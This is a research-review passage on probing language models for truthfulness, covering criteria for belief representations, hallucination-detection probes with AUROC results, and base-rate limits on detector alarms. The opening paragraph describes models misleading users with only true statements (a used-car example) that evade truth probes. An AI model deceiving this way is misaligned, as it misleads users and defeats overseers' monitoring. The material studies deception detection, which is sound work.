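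Even a perfect detector of false statements would miss some deception. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) reports that some open models can reliably mislead without stating anything false. For example, if a user asks whether a used car has been in an accident, a model might reply that the car passed inspection last month, which may be accurate but still leave the wrong impression. When each claim is true and the model represents it as true, a truth probe has no falsehood to detect.

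### Four standards for a belief

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four conditions for calling an internal representation a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Each can be met to a greater or lesser degree. Nobody has tested the heads selected by SPACE against all four, but the requirements for each test are fairly clear.

Accuracy means being mostly right on questions where the model should have true beliefs. TruthfulQA is a poor test of it, because Lin and colleagues wrote the questions to draw out misconceptions. Suppose a model believes the false answer to 30% of the questions. A head that perfectly reflected its beliefs would not match the labels on those questions, while a head that tracked the style of the reference answers might match nearly all of them. Ranking heads by accuracy would then put the wrong head first.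 Simple factual questions that the model answers correctly in many different forms would make a fairer test.

A coherent probe should classify statements consistently across negations, combinations and rewordings. If it classifies "The capital of Australia is Canberra" as true, it should also classify "Canberra is Australia's capital" as true and "The capital of Australia is not Canberra" as false. SPACE's answer pairs do not enforce this consistency because they contrast two answers to a question rather than a claim and its denial. Testing for coherence requires new sentences and a fixed choice of which side of the probe means "true", but no new training.

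Uniformity requires that the representation can be decoded the same way across subjects. Herrmann and Levinstein count a direction that flips between subjects as two different codes. SPACE's intersection rule does not test for uniformity, because two tasks can share a head without sharing a direction in it. Applying one task's probe to the other task's texts would test this. Some failure would be tolerable, since Herrmann and Levinstein include the condition partly because a scattered representation would be of little use to researchers.

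Use is the hardest condition to check. Editing the selected heads in SPACE changed the answers, but a belief should affect more than the answer to one question. In Herrmann and Levinstein's example, a model must choose between an umbrella, a newspaper and an apple on a rainy day. If researchers push its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" toward false, it should choose the newspaper. An edit that only made the model more cautious would not produce this pattern. Researchers could run a similar test on a head by pushing its activation for "The capital of Australia is Canberra" toward false and checking whether the model also changes its answer about where the country's parliament meets.

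A head that met all four conditions would be good evidence of a belief, but the model could still use that belief to deceive. Herrmann and Levinstein note that true beliefs help a deceiver as much as they help an honest speaker. Truthfulness also depends on whether the model's answers match its beliefs, including when a user would prefer a different answer.

### Warnings about long answers

A signal can help catch errors without being a belief. In *Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation*, Han, Band and colleagues (2025) had models write long answers, used GPT-4o mini to split them into single claims, and ran each claim separately through a model. A probe then predicted from the activations whether Wikipedia or a web search would support the claim. They trained the probe on one set of topics and tested it on biographies.

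| Model that supplies the activations | AUROC on its own answers | AUROC on answers by GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.726 | 0.625 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.736 | 0.653 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.745 | 0.691 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.758 | 0.708 |

The probes matched or beat methods that sample several answers and compare them, using as little as a hundredth of the computation. They also did much better than the probes that Servedio and colleagues tested on borderline questions, probably in part because long answers mix easy claims with hard ones.

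The last column shows that a Llama model's activations as it processes GPT-4o mini's claims help predict whether those claims are correct. It can't measure what GPT-4o mini believes, because the activations come from a different model. Familiarity could account for some of the predictive power, since a true but obscure claim that no source mentions gets the same label as an invented one.

How useful a warning is also depends on how common errors are. Take a detector that catches 80% of wrong claims and raises a false alarm on 20% of correct ones, and suppose that 5% of claims are wrong. Out of 1,000 claims, 50 are wrong and the detector flags 40 of them. It also flags 190 of the 950 correct ones. The share of alarms that are right is

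$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.05}{0.8 \times 0.05 + 0.2 \times 0.95} = \frac{0.04}{0.23} \approx 17\%$$

If 40% of claims were wrong, 73% of the same detector's alarms would be correct. Many probing studies balance their data so that half the answers are wrong, which makes a detector's alarms look far more reliable than they would be for a model that rarely errs. If 5% of claims were wrong, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 4% for half the alarms to be correct.

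The detector in this example is better than any in the table. If scores for correct and wrong claims follow normal curves of equal width, its AUROC is about 0.88. Under the same assumption, a detector with an AUROC of 0.758 that caught 80% of errors would also flag 44% of correct claims, and only about 9% of the claims it flagged would be wrong.

Such a detector is a bad basis for telling users that a claim is false, but it could help a fact-checker choose which claims to check. A fact-checker who checked the 230 claims flagged by the better detector would find 40 of the 50 errors, compared with about 12 if they checked 230 claims at random.
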